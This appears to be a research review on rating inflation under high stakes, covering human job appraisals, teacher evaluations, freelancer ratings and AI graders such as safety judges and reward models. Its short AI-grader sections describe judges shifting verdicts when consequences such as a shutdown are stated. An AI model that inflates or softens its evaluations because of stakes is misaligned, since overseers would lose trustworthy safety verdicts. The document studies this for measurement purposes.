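# Rating inflation under high stakes, in human raters and AI graders

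## What rating inflation is and how it can be detected

Rating inflation is the habit of giving people or their work higher scores than they deserve. Psychologists have complained about it in job appraisals for about a century. In 1951, two of them, Taylor and Wherry, proposed that it gets worse when the score has consequences, so a manager would rate a subordinate more generously when the rating helps decide a raise than when it is only used for research. The same concern now applies to AI systems, which grade student essays, scientific papers and the behaviour of other AI systems.

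One way to detect rating inflation is to compare the scores a rater gives in confidence with the official scores the same rater gives the same people, which can affect their pay and contracts. For *Assessing Principals' Assessments*, Grissom and Loeb (2017) interviewed 98 school principals in Miami-Dade County, Florida, in 2012 and asked each to rate a few teachers in confidence on a six-point scale, where 1 meant "very ineffective". The principals gave their official ratings just weeks later, according to *Do Principals Really Think All Teachers are Effective?*, the two researchers' account for general readers in Education Next. Thirteen teachers got a 1 or a 2 in the interviews for both their classroom work and their work outside it. Those thirteen averaged 3.2 on the official four-point form, where 3 means "effective".

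Appraisal researchers classify ratings by how they are used. An *administrative rating* informs a decision about the ratee (the person or system rated), such as pay, dismissal or, for an AI model, release. A *developmental rating* serves only to help the ratee improve. A *research rating* stays with the researchers and has no consequences. Jawahar and Williams (1998), in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, give the reasoning behind these categories. A manager is free to record her true opinion when the rating is confidential, and she has reason to name weak spots when she wants to train somebody, but she may prefer to avoid an unpleasant conversation when she is deciding on a raise. The *purpose effect* is any change in the ratings of the same work caused by the purpose alone.

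### Why a high average proves little

*Leniency* is a rater's tendency to score higher than the work deserves, or higher than other raters do. *Severity* is the opposite tendency. Researchers disagree about which comparison defines leniency. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) reviewed more than 20 articles from three psychology journals and found four verbal definitions and three statistical ones. By far the most popular statistic compared the average rating with the midpoint of the scale and counted anything above it as leniency. That works only if the average employee belongs at the midpoint, and employers spend a good deal of money on hiring and training so that their employees will perform above it.

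Another approach is to check whether most ratings fall at the high end of the scale. McNeal (2019), in *The Effects of Rater Performance and Perspective on Rating Leniency*, objects that this assumes true performance follows a bell curve. Comparing managers this way also assumes that their teams are equally good, so a good manager with a good team would look lenient.

An average rating alone can't show whether ratings are inflated. In the confidential interviews, where their ratings carried no consequences, the Miami principals still gave their teachers' overall classroom work an average of 4.77 out of 6. Most of the teachers may have been good, or principals may be generous even in private.

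Proving leniency in the strict sense requires knowing what the work deserved. McNeal calls comparison with true performance the gold standard but says it is unattainable, so researchers estimate true performance using a panel of experts who watch under ideal conditions, the average of several ordinary raters, or an objective count. One study compared students' ratings of their own class participation with how often they had spoken. Most jobs have no such count, and there is little need for ratings where one exists.

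### The two-purpose test

The purpose effect is easier to measure because it doesn't require knowing what score the work deserves. Raters score the same work on the same form, and the experimenter changes only what they are told about how the score will be used. Since the work is the same in both conditions, its quality cancels out when the experimenter subtracts one average score from the other.

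The Miami comparison doesn't meet this standard, because the interviews used a six-point scale and the official form used a four-point scale with different headings. The principals also had a few more weeks to watch their teachers between the two ratings. Memory can affect such comparisons too. A rater who scores the same essay twice in an afternoon may remember her first score and repeat it, which is a good reason to split raters at random into two groups and tell each group a different purpose for the scores.

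An AI grader that keeps no memory between runs can grade the same item twice without that problem. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge the same 1,520 AI responses under four versions of the instructions, so each response served as its own control. One version was neutral, and the other three each added one sentence about the consequences of the scores. For a grader that answers only "safe" or "unsafe", this kind of test measures the *verdict shift*, the percentage-point change in how often it answers "unsafe" when only the stated consequences change.

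The comparison can still mislead because AI graders sometimes change their verdict on an identical prompt, and they also react to wording. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) measured both effects in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* They ran each identical prompt three times to get a background rate of changed verdicts, then reworded the safety policy without changing its meaning. The rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the background rate. A sentence about consequences might therefore change verdicts merely because it adds text. The obvious control is a sentence of similar length that doesn't mention consequences, but the neutral condition of Gupta and colleagues has none. Still, there is no obvious reason for wording effects to always push verdicts the same way, so a consistent direction across many items and several judges is better evidence than the size of any single shift.

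For ratings on a scale, researchers report the *effect size d*. They subtract the average research rating from the average administrative rating and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread. If administrative ratings average 3.9, research ratings average 3.7 and the standard deviation is 0.8, then d is (3.9 − 3.7) / 0.8 = 0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare a study that used a five-point scale with one that used a hundred-point scale.

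A positive d shows that the purpose of a rating affects the score, but not which of the two scores is right. Most researchers trust the confidential score more because the rater has less reason to distort it, but that is an argument about motives and needs its own evidence.

### Severity, purpose and favouritism

It helps to write a rating as a sum:

rating = quality of the work + the rater's general leniency + shift due to the purpose + favour towards this ratee + noise

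People often run the middle three terms together under the word "bias", and each takes different data to find.

Detecting general leniency or severity requires several raters on the same work or an *anchor set*, a fixed set of items that trusted humans have already scored. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade the same 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. All 12 correlated about equally well with the human scores, between .47 and .56, because correlation ignores any constant that a grader adds or subtracts. The usual check on an AI grader is whether it agrees with humans about which essays are better, and that check can miss a large difference in severity. Every model received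 the same grading instructions, and none of the spread came from a change in stated consequences.

Measuring the purpose effect requires the two-purpose test just described, because a grader's general severity doesn't show how much its ratings change with the purpose. For example, a judge that fails 40% of responses in a neutral setting and 30% when a shutdown is at stake has a large purpose effect, even though it is still harsher than a judge that fails 20% in both settings.

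Favouritism shows up only when someone compares ratees with each other. McNeal describes a well-known form, the similar-to-me error, in which raters give higher scores to people who share their background. Testing whether consequences bring out favouritism requires ratings of the same people with and without consequences, plus some facts about those people. *A Field-Study of Performance-Appraisal Purpose* (Harris et al., 1995) used such data on 223 employees. The administrative ratings were more lenient than the research ratings, and only the administrative ratings were significantly related to seniority. This is a hint more than a finding, because a significant link in only one set does not show that the two links differ significantly. Grissom and Loeb instead predicted each teacher's official score from the confidential one and checked who scored above the prediction. Novice teachers did,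 which may reflect kindness to beginners more than unfair favouritism.

Comparing a grader's ratings under two purposes won't reveal favouritism that is equally strong under both. Detecting that requires an outside standard. *AiraXiv* (2026), a study of a publishing platform with AI reviewers, provides a rough one in the accept and reject decisions of human experts. The AI reviewers gave AI-written papers lower average scores than human-written ones, both among the papers the humans accepted and among those they rejected. This is evidence against AI reviewers favouring AI writing, though accepted papers can vary widely in quality, and the AI-written ones may have been weaker.

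### What a small shift does at a pass mark

Raising every rating by only a quarter of a standard deviation can cut the number of people who fail by about 40%. Suppose ratings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and everyone more than 1.5 standard deviations below the average fails. Then 6.7% fail. If every rating rises by 0.25 standard deviations and the pass mark stays the same, only people who started more than 1.75 standard deviations below the old average still fail, and they make up 4.0%.

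So 2.7 more people in every hundred pass, and the number of failures drops by 40%. If the original ratings were right, the extra passes are *false acceptances*, meaning work that passed but should have failed. A d of 0.25 is realistic because it is the average Jawahar and Williams found across 22 experiments before correcting for unreliable ratings.

A uniform rise does this damage only if the pass mark is fixed. If the rule is instead to fail the bottom 6.7%, the same people fail. The effect also depends on who gets the extra points. A rater could lift just those 2.7% over the line and leave every other score alone. Failures would drop by the same 40%, but the average would rise by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation. Anyone who looked only at d would miss this inflation, which is a good reason to count failures as well as compare averages.

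Real scales also have a maximum. If every rating on a five-point scale rises by one point, the 4s become 5s but the 5s stay at 5, so good and excellent people get the same rating. This is *range restriction*, in which ratings bunch in a narrow part of the scale and no longer separate the people rated. Saal and colleagues distinguish it from central tendency, the special case in which a timid rater bunches everyone around the midpoint, and note that bunching at the top harms decisions at least as much.

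In the official Miami ratings, only 2.9% of teachers fell below "effective" on any of the seven standards that principals scored. On the standard for classroom instruction, 48% got "effective" and 51% "highly effective". But in the confidential interviews, principals put 15% of teachers in the bottom half of the scale for their overall classroom work. The official and confidential scores still ranked teachers fairly similarly. Grissom and Loeb found a correlation of 0.55 between them, and Harris et al. found a correlation of 0.58 between the two sets of scores in their study.

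That helps a school somewhat when it wants to pick its best teachers for a prize, but much less when it is deciding whose contract to end. A rule such as "below effective, no renewal" almost never applies, because almost nobody is rated below effective. When a principal privately gives a teacher a 1, the superintendent sees a 3 on her form. When all the ratings fall within one point of each other, a principal's bad mood while scoring a single item can also outweigh a real difference in teaching. For researchers studying whether a hiring test predicts performance, bunched ratings will make the test look weaker than it is.

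### Three kinds of AI grader

A *safety judge* is a language model that labels another model's response safe or unsafe. It is given a written safety policy and either the user's request and the response or a record of everything an AI agent did. In some setups, it judges only the request. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026), the judge assigns the text a category, such as violence and hate, and a severity level, and the policy determines which combinations are unsafe. A neutral remark about historical discrimination against women is categorised as violence and hate but has low severity, so it counts as safe. Most safety judges are general-purpose models, though a few developers train specialised ones. According to Weng and colleagues, model rankings, deployment decisions and reports from red teams (testers who try to provoke bad behaviour) all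 rely on these verdicts. If a judge wrongly labels responses safe, an unsafe system can reach users.

An *AI reviewer* reads a scientific paper and writes a review, often with a score. In the largest trial so far, the major AI conference AAAI-26 added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers (King and Worthington, 2026, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*). *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the AI reviews cost under a dollar per paper and took less than a day in total. On the *AiraXiv* platform, AI reviewers also gave scores, and a paper that human experts accepted scored higher than one they rejected about 78% of the time. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) lists acceptance decisions and awards among the steps that language models could take over. An AI review written to help an author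 revise is a developmental rating, but it becomes an administrative one when an editor uses it to accept or reject the paper.

A *reward model* is used to train another model. It takes a request and a candidate response and returns a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, without anyone needing to check individual scores. A safety judge that passes one bad response makes one mistake, but a reward model that overrates a certain kind of bad response trains the other model to produce more of it. Raising every score by the same amount does less harm, because training depends mostly on the differences between scores. Many reward models take no instructions, so there is nowhere to state what the scores are for. The two-purpose test therefore works only on reward models that are language models grading from a written prompt.

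## Experiments that change the stated purpose of human ratings

Researchers have tested how the stated purpose of ratings affects human raters since at least 1951, when Taylor and Wherry published *A Study of Leniency in Two Rating Systems*. *The Impact of Rater Personality and Purpose of Appraisal on Performance Ratings* (Marmet, 2015) recounts that they collected ratings of military officers under two conditions. In the "experimental" condition, they told the raters that the scores were for research only. In the "for keeps" condition, the scores had administrative consequences, and the average was much higher. Jawahar and Williams put the sample at 14,712, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

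Taylor and Wherry found that the purpose of the rating affected scores more on graphic scales than on forced-choice forms. On a graphic scale, the rater marks a point on a line from poor to good, so she can see which marks will help the person she is rating. A forced-choice form is designed to hide this. It might list four compliments, such as "explains things clearly" and "keeps the equipment in order", and ask for the two that fit the person best. Only some of the compliments earn points, and a rater who wants to be generous has to guess which ones. The designers choose them beforehand by checking which statements people pick more often for good performers than for poor ones.

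How well a forced-choice form hides its scoring depends on the statements in it. In *A Methodological Study of Forced-Choice Performance Rating*, Highland and Berkshire (1951) built six versions of a form for rating instructors at US Air Force technical schools and compared ordinary scores with those raters gave when told to aim as high as possible. Raters could noticeably inflate scores on the two versions that mixed favourable and unfavourable statements in the same block. Those versions also agreed least with supervisors' rankings of the instructors (correlations of 0.53 and 0.56). Versions with four favourable statements in each block generally did better. The study measured how far raters can inflate scores when they try, not the effect of changing the stated purpose, and Highland and Berkshire expected less inflation in normal use.

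### Why single experiments disagreed

Over the next four decades, about half of the experiments on rating purpose did not find the effect. Jawahar and Williams list 15 studies that support Taylor and Wherry and 10 that don't. Many of the experiments were too small to settle the question.

Couture and Barnes-Farrell (1983) ran a typical experiment of this kind, reported in *Effects of Rating Purpose and Rater Self-Esteem on Performance Ratings*. They showed 71 psychology students a videotape of a worker sorting marbles. They told 34 students that their ratings would help decide whether the worker got a pay raise, and the other 37 that their ratings would help advise the worker on how to improve. Each student then answered seven questions on a seven-point scale, for a total score between 7 and 49. The pay-raise group averaged 31.3 and the feedback group 29.4, but the difference was not statistically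 significant.

That result is weak evidence about whether the effect exists. If the true d were 0.25, an experiment with 71 raters would detect it less than one time in five. A four-in-five chance would require about 250 raters in each group.

Couture and Barnes-Farrell found a significant difference among students with low self-esteem, whose ratings averaged 33.6 when the purpose was a pay raise and 29.6 when it was feedback. Students with high self-esteem gave nearly the same ratings for both purposes. However, the interaction between self-esteem and purpose was not significant, so the study does not establish that the stated purpose affects the two groups differently. The pay-raise group also included only 15 students with low self-esteem.

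### The average of 22 studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so it can detect an effect that most of them are too small to detect alone. For theirs, Jawahar and Williams searched journals, databases and dissertations, and twice emailed management scholars to ask for unpublished work. They found about 50 candidate studies and kept the 22 that collected ratings for an administrative purpose and for either research or development, and that reported enough data to calculate the effect size d. These studies had a total sample of 57,775.

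The average d was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.38. The interval excludes zero, so the average effect is probably real. Jawahar and Williams also give a corrected figure of 0.32, which they round to "one-third of a standard deviation" in their summary.

The correction accounts for noise in the ratings. Two supervisors who know the same employee often give her different scores. This random disagreement doesn't change the average rating, but it widens the spread. Since d is the difference in average ratings divided by the spread, noise makes d look too small. Researchers correct for this by dividing d by the square root of the reliability, which is the share of the variation in ratings that isn't noise. The 22 studies reported reliability inconsistently, so Jawahar and Williams used a value of 0.60 from earlier research. Dividing 0.25 by the square root of 0.60 (about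 0.77) gives 0.32.

The corrected figure measures the inflation relative to the real differences between employees. But 0.25 is the right figure for working out how many extra people pass, because an employer applies the pass mark to the noisy ratings that managers give.

### Why Jawahar and Williams counted every study equally

Most meta-analyses give more weight to larger studies because chance distorts them less. Here, that weighting would have let three military studies determine the result. Pritchard, Peters and Harris (1973) studied 34,504 naval appraisals, Taylor and Wherry studied 14,712 ratings, and Berkshire and Highland (1953) studied 4,053. These three studies make up 92% of the sample, and the other 19 average about 240 each.

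Jawahar and Williams therefore gave all 22 studies the same weight, which produced an average d of 0.25. They also ran the usual weighted analysis, which produced an average of 0.40. When they left out the naval study, the weighted average fell to 0.31, but the unweighted average fell only to 0.24. Those figures imply that the naval study's d was about 0.46.

The unweighted average is the better guide to what another organisation should expect, because one navy's results don't dominate it. However, it counts a small classroom experiment as much as the naval study. Newer methods fall between these two approaches. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, which covers 132 samples, weights each study using both the chance error within studies and the real variation between them, so larger studies count for more but don't dominate.

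Berkshire and Highland's 1953 article, one of the three large studies, may not belong in the pool. Its title is nearly the same as that of their 1951 report, and its d was only 0.10. If that figure also comes from telling raters to aim high, it measures how well a form resists deliberate inflation. Removing the study from an unweighted average of 22 studies would raise d by less than 0.01.

Researchers may also have left studies that found no effect unpublished. Jawahar and Williams calculated that it would take 528 such studies to bring the average effect down to practically zero, but by the same formula, only 33 would bring it down to 0.10. Given how hard they searched, 33 missing studies seems unlikely, but it isn't absurd.

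### Where the effect is larger

The effect was largest when real managers rated real employees. Jawahar and Williams sorted the studies in seven ways and calculated a corrected d for each group:

| What differed between studies | Corrected d (number of studies) |
|---|---|
| Setting | Field 0.41 (16); laboratory 0.09 (6) |
| Rater | Member of an organisation 0.50 (8); student 0.22 (14) |
| Direction | Rating subordinates 0.40 (11); rating superiors 0.09 (8) |
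| What the rater saw | Live work 0.41 (16); written description 0.15 (4); video −0.04 (2) |
| Rating form | Graphic scale 0.34 (19); forced choice 0.18 (3); behaviourally anchored scale 0.03 (2) |
| Number of purposes | One 0.31 (15); several 0.36 (7) |
| What the rater gave | Rating 0.34 (20); decision, such as a raise 0.32 (3) |

Jawahar and Williams report significant differences by setting, type of rater and direction, and between live work and video. The evidence for the first three is weaker than that suggests. Their test statistics were 1.94, 1.82 and 1.82, below the 1.96 that the usual two-sided test requires. They are significant only on a one-sided test, which looks only for the predicted difference and not its opposite. That test is defensible because Jawahar and Williams had predicted which way each difference would go, but they made 11 comparisons, and some could have been significant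 by chance.

The rows also overlap. The 16 field studies are the same 16 in which raters saw live work, and the six laboratory studies are the four with written descriptions plus the two with videos. So the first and fourth rows largely report the same finding. The figure for video comes from two studies with a total of 268 people.

The effects of setting and rater type are harder to separate. Only six studies were done in the laboratory, so at least eight of the 14 student studies took place in the field, but Jawahar and Williams don't give a separate average for those. If all six laboratory studies used students, the eight student field studies would have an average corrected d of about 0.32, between the 0.09 for laboratory studies and the 0.50 for organisational raters. Both setting and rater type would then seem to matter. But some of the laboratory studies may have used organisational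 raters, which would change the estimate.

The low figure for rating superiors may have little to do with employees and their bosses. Judging by their titles, six of the 22 studies asked students to evaluate a course or a lecturer. Unlike employees, students don't risk having to work for the next five years with someone they rated poorly.

The figure for organisational raters matters most to an employer. Before correction it was 0.39, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.55. In the earlier example, 6.7% of people would fall below the pass mark in a confidential rating. If every rating rose by 0.39 standard deviations, only 2.9% would fail, less than half as many.

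The effect in laboratories may be small because the stated consequences weren't convincing, so the small effect is poor evidence that consequences don't matter. A student who watches a stranger sort marbles may not believe that her rating will affect his pay, and nothing happens to her if it does. A manager, by contrast, has to keep working with the staff she rates.

The comparison of rating forms is inconclusive on its own. None of the differences between forms was significant, and the forced-choice figure comes from only three studies, by Taylor and Wherry, Berkshire and Highland, and Sharon and Bartlett (1969). The two studies of behaviourally anchored scales, on which an example of behaviour illustrates each score, give a confidence interval from −0.80 to 0.84, which is too wide to settle the question. Taylor and Wherry's comparison is more persuasive because they tested a graphic scale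 and a forced-choice form in the same study.

Raising the stakes further made little difference. Jawahar and Williams expected raters to be more lenient when one score would affect several decisions at once, such as tenure, salary and promotion, and when managers decided on a raise directly instead of giving a rating. Neither prediction held, though only three studies looked at direct decisions.

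### Some settings show no effect or the reverse

The effect in any one organisation could be far from the average of 0.32. Jawahar and Williams also report a credibility interval of −0.46 to 1.11, which estimates how much the true effect varies from one setting to another. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, about a fifth of settings would show equal or lower ratings when the stakes are high, and about a third would show inflation of more than half a standard deviation.

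Bernardin (1978), who studied students' ratings of their instructors, found the most negative result (d = −0.40), meaning that the administrative ratings were harsher. Sharon and Bartlett also found a slightly negative result (d = −0.09).

The credibility interval is probably too wide. To calculate it, Jawahar and Williams subtracted the variation due to chance, which they put at only 2% of the total. That figure would be right if every study had 2,626 people, the average in the pool. But 19 of the 22 studies were far smaller, and small samples vary more by chance. Allowing for their size raises chance's share to at least 15% and narrows the interval to at most −0.41 to 1.05. The interval would still include zero unless most of the studies were tiny, so an organisation that wants to know whether its own managers inflate ratings has to test them.

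Some of the variation may come from the raters themselves. Marmet studied 138 managers in a consumer products company who had rated 448 subordinates twice, first for development and then, about five months later, to help determine bonuses. He tested whether six personality traits changed how managers responded to the two purposes. The clearest pattern was that more sociable managers gave higher developmental ratings but lower bonus ratings, although he had predicted that they would be especially generous when a bonus was at stake. His results don't show how large the purpose effect was, because the developmental form had 58 questions and the bonus form had one.

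### What earlier reviews found

Earlier meta-analyses gave conflicting answers, but only one of them compared the level of ratings under different purposes. According to Jawahar and Williams, that analysis, by Murphy and three colleagues (1986), covered nine experiments. The average d was more than 1.7 in the two that used written descriptions of imaginary employees, and 0.26 in the seven where raters observed someone's behaviour. Jawahar and Williams found the opposite pattern, with a corrected d of 0.15 across four studies of written descriptions. Neither figure for written descriptions deserves much trust, because two extra studies were enough to turn a very large effect into a small one. The figures for observed behaviour agree much better, since Murphy and colleagues' 0.26 is close to the uncorrected 0.32 that Jawahar and Williams found across 16 studies.

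The other reviews examined whether purpose changes how ratings correlate with factors such as race or test scores. They can't show whether administrative ratings are inflated, because raising every rating by the same amount leaves correlations unchanged.

Kraiger and Ford (1985) offer evidence on favouritism. The correlation between employees' race and their ratings was 0.17 in 18 studies of administrative ratings and 0.16 in 37 studies of research ratings, so there was no sign that consequences made racial differences larger. This comparison would not detect a bias that was equally strong under both purposes.

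An experiment by Dobbins, Cardy and Truxillo (1986) suggests instead that high stakes can bring out favouritism by sex. According to Marmet, they told raters that their scores of professors would be used to check a rating scale, to give the professors feedback or to decide on pay and promotion. Raters scored male professors as more effective than female ones only when pay and promotion were at stake, and only when the raters were men. But a difference found for only one purpose and one sex of rater can arise by chance when researchers compare many subgroups, so the result needs repeating.

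Purpose can also change which parts of the job a rater cares about. Zedeck and Cascio (1982) asked people to rate workers for a merit raise, for development or for a decision about whether to keep them, and the raters weighted the same aspects of performance differently depending on the purpose. Jawahar and Williams had to leave this experiment out because it measured the spread of the ratings instead of their average. Administrative ratings can differ from research ratings even when their averages are identical.

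### Purpose also changes how well raters agree

Two supervisors rating the same employee agree less when the ratings have consequences. Their scores for overall performance correlate at about 0.61 when the ratings are for research and about 0.45 when they are for administrative purposes. The gap is similar for narrower ratings. The correlations are 0.52 and 0.38 for the core tasks of the job, and 0.56 and 0.36 for helpfulness and other good citizenship at work.

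The drop in agreement suggests that supervisors raise some people's ratings more than others' and differ in whose they raise most, since raising everyone's equally would not reduce agreement. Ratings bunching near the top of the scale could also contribute.

The drop from 0.61 to 0.45 is large. A correlation of 0.61 means that 61% of the variation in ratings is common to both supervisors and 39% is particular to one of them. The correlation would fall to 0.45 if the part particular to each supervisor nearly doubled and the common part didn't change, or if the common part shrank by about half and the particular part didn't change.

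These figures cover more than 200 samples of working supervisors, but they don't come from experiments. Companies that collected administrative ratings may have differed in other ways from those that took part in research. For instance, a researcher may design a clearer form than a personnel department does, or choose supervisors who know the employees well, so part of the gap may be due to better measurement in the research samples. But the gap remains among forms with several questions, so form length can't explain all of it.

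Lower agreement should make administrative ratings harder to predict, and this seems to happen with job interviews. Jawahar and Williams cite a meta-analysis by McDaniel and three colleagues (1994) in which interview scores correlated 0.47 with research ratings and 0.36 with administrative ones. A fall in agreement from 0.61 to 0.45 would by itself reduce a correlation of 0.47 to about 0.40, which would account for more than half of the difference. Tests of mental ability showed the opposite pattern, correlating 0.57 with research ratings and 0.83 with administrative ones, but the administrative figure came from only 10 studies with 581 people. For personality tests, the two correlations were almost the same.

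The gap in agreement is also relevant to the corrected figure of 0.32, because Jawahar and Williams assumed a reliability of 0.60 for every rating, which is about right for research ratings but too high for administrative ones. Using 0.45 for all ratings would give a corrected d of 0.37, so the assumption makes little difference to the conclusion.

By the standard formula for averaging raters, the mean of two supervisors' administrative ratings has a reliability of 0.62, about the same as one supervisor's research rating. An employer who ties pay to ratings may therefore need twice as many raters as a researcher to get equally consistent scores. Even then, averaging reduces only the errors on which the supervisors differ. If both add half a point because a raise is at stake, the average will also be half a point too high.

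## Field studies that compare ratings with and without consequences

Laboratory experiments may understate the purpose effect because nothing depends on the ratings. Jawahar and Williams found a much larger effect in field settings. A few researchers have collected two sets of ratings for the same employees, one confidential and one with real consequences.

### How Miami principals used the two scales

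Grissom and Loeb asked each principal about three or four teachers whose students took state tests in maths or reading. Principals couldn't fill the sample with their favourites because the researchers selected the teachers, drawing half at random from those with below-median *value added* and the other half from those above the median. Value added is an estimate of how much a teacher raises test scores after allowing for the students' earlier results and background.

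The district calculated half of each teacher's official evaluation from test-score growth. The principal's scores on the seven standards made up the other half.

In the interviews, principals put 17% to 21% of teachers in the bottom half of the scale on each of four aspects of classroom work, such as motivating students. For work outside the classroom, such as helping colleagues, the range was 26% to 34%. On the official form, fewer than 1% of teachers in the district got a 1 or a 2 on any standard except professionalism.

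The teachers who had both ratings show where the low scores went:

| Private rating of classroom work (out of 6) | Teachers | Average official score (out of 4) | Average value added, in standard deviations (teachers with an estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.14 | none available |
| 2 | 12 | 3.23 | −0.99 (6) |
| 3 | 39 | 3.20 | −0.42 (12) |
| 4 | 71 | 3.37 | −0.57 (31) |
| 5 | 120 | 3.60 | −0.08 (52) |
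| 6 | 94 | 3.77 | 0.48 (56) |

Average official scores for teaching rose with each step in the principal's private rating from 3 upwards. Below that they were flat, and teachers whose principals privately thought them slightly ineffective averaged about 3.2, the same as those thought very ineffective. The official scores therefore don't seem to distinguish weak teaching from very weak teaching, though only 14 teachers got a private 1 or 2, too few to rule out a small difference. For work outside the classroom, official scores rose at every step of the private ratings, from 3.11 to 3.81.

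### How much of the ranking survived

The two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.55, which rises to 0.62 after Grissom and Loeb correct for noise. If both forms had measured exactly the same thing, noise would have lowered the correlation from 1 to 0.89. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.55 means that the two forms put a random pair of teachers in the same order about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and about 85% if noise were the only difference. Much of the ranking is therefore the same on both forms, but noise does not explain all of the differences.

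The length of the official form probably helped. A principal who uses only 3s and 4s can still produce eight different totals across seven standards. With a single overall question, she could have sorted her teachers into only two groups.

The official ratings also predicted value added about as well as the private ones. In maths, the correlation with the estimate that gives most weight to recent years was 0.31 for the official ratings and 0.42 for the private ones. In reading, it was 0.22 for both. When Grissom and Loeb used only that school year's test results, the official ratings had the higher correlation in maths (0.27 against 0.18). If the stakes had badly distorted the principals' judgments, the private ratings should have had a clearer advantage.

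Principals' answers to one private question, about how well a teacher gets high test scores, correlated 0.58 with value added in maths, while the best of the seven official standards reached 0.26. This gap is weaker evidence of candour than it seems, because none of the standards covered test scores directly and a principal could answer the private question by remembering last year's results.

Harris et al. expected administrative and research ratings to rank employees quite differently, so they were surprised that the two correlated at 0.58. They had obtained the research ratings for a validation study, which checks whether a measure such as a hiring test predicts job performance. The predictor correlated significantly with the research ratings but not with the administrative ones. The difference between these two correlations was not itself significant, so this is only a hint that the confidential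 research ratings were more accurate.

Stakes may harm some raters' rankings more than others'. *A Field Study of the Effects of Rating Purpose* (Greguras, Robie and colleagues, 2003) compared ratings from subordinates with ratings from peers. Real differences between the people rated explained more of the variation in subordinates' ratings when the purpose was developmental than when it was administrative. For peers' ratings, the share explained did not differ by purpose.

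### Which teachers gained

Grissom and Loeb used private scores to predict official ones, then checked whose official score was higher than predicted. This method shows only who gained relative to colleagues with the same private score, so it can't detect an increase that everybody received.

Ratings of novices, meaning teachers in their first two years, were 0.78 standard deviations higher than predicted. Principals may have been acting out of kindness, or protecting the teachers with the least job security. Job security can't be the whole explanation, because teachers with two full years of experience also lacked tenure and their ratings showed no such increase. The estimate for novices fell to 0.58 and was no longer statistically significant once Grissom and Loeb accounted for differences between schools and principals. Ratings of teachers with more than 20 years in the district were about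 0.3 standard deviations higher than predicted, and that result held up better.

Black teachers' official scores were about 0.3 standard deviations below what their private scores predicted. Grissom and Loeb found a gap of similar size when they compared teachers within the same school, but it was no longer significant in that small sample, and they call the evidence inconclusive. Noise in the private scores could also produce such a gap. If principals rated Black teachers lower on both the private and official forms, a noisy private score would predict only part of the official difference, and the rest would look like a penalty that appeared only when the stakes were high.

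Principals also gave slightly lower ratings to teachers who missed more work, by at most 0.08 standard deviations for ten days of absence. Together, the measured characteristics of teachers, schools and principals explained only about a tenth of the variation in which teachers were rated higher than predicted. Some schools inflated ratings more than others, and Grissom and Loeb mostly could not explain why.

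### Public and private ratings of freelancers

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) analyses ratings from an online labour market where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and data entry. When a contract ends, the employer gives the worker a public score of one to five stars, which counts towards the average on the worker's profile. In 2014, the platform added a private question to the same form, so employers gave both ratings in one sitting, whereas the principals had filled in their two forms weeks apart. The platform asked employers whether they would hire the worker again for a similar project, and told them that no worker or other employer would see the answer.

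| Would you hire this worker again? (private) | Share of employers | Gave three stars or fewer in public | Gave more than 4.75 stars in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 0% | 95.7% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 1% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 17% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 62% | 15.7% |

About 15% of employers gave a negative answer in private, but judging by the table, fewer than 6% gave three stars or fewer in public. (Filippas and colleagues put the public figure below 4%, apparently because they counted all contracts over a longer period.) Of the employers who would definitely not rehire the worker, 28% gave four stars or more. Satisfied employers almost never gave a bad public score. As in Miami, low public scores were scarce, but scores still partly tracked private opinion, since the chance of a near-perfect score fell with each step down in private satisfaction.

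In March 2015, after ten months of collecting private ratings, the platform announced that it would show each worker's average private rating on his profile. It updated the average only after every five new ratings, so a worker couldn't tell which employer had given him a low one. By then, employers gave private ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

Private ratings began to rise soon after the change. Better hiring could have caused the rise, so Filippas and colleagues checked the ratings against the employers' written comments. They trained a model on earlier comments to predict the private rating from the text, and measured how far the actual ratings exceeded the predictions. The gap grew by 0.13 points on average, and by about the same amount when they compared only ratings by the same employer. That is a small shift on a scale from 0 to 10, but each rating also had limited consequences because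 it was only one part of an average.

This comes close to a two-purpose test in the field, since the platform changed the consequences of the rating while keeping the same question. However, it changed the rules for all employers at once, which left no comparison group under the old rules. The conclusion therefore depends on the comments having measured satisfaction the same way before and after the change.

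### What happens over several years

Standards can also drift too slowly for a single experiment to capture. In 2007, 33% of contracts on the labour market got a perfect five stars, and by 2016, 85% did. Employers whose comment was "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Filippas and colleagues used the text of the comments to estimate how satisfied employers were. They attribute between 57% and 68% of the rise in average scores to lower standards, and the rest to better work or better matches.

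The public scores seem to have become less reliable for ranking workers as they bunched at the top. The share of variation in the scores that was noise, meaning that differences between workers didn't explain it, rose from 32% in 2007 to 70% in 2016. Part of that rise could be an artefact of workers completing more jobs per quarter in later years, because with only two or three scores per worker, some noise is counted as a real difference between workers. Filippas and colleagues report similar results when they change the minimum number of jobs, so this is less likely to explain the whole rise. The Miami ratings come from the first year in which Florida law required high-stakes evaluation of every teacher, so they can't show whether the ranking there stayed reliable for as long.

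### Weaknesses of the field comparisons

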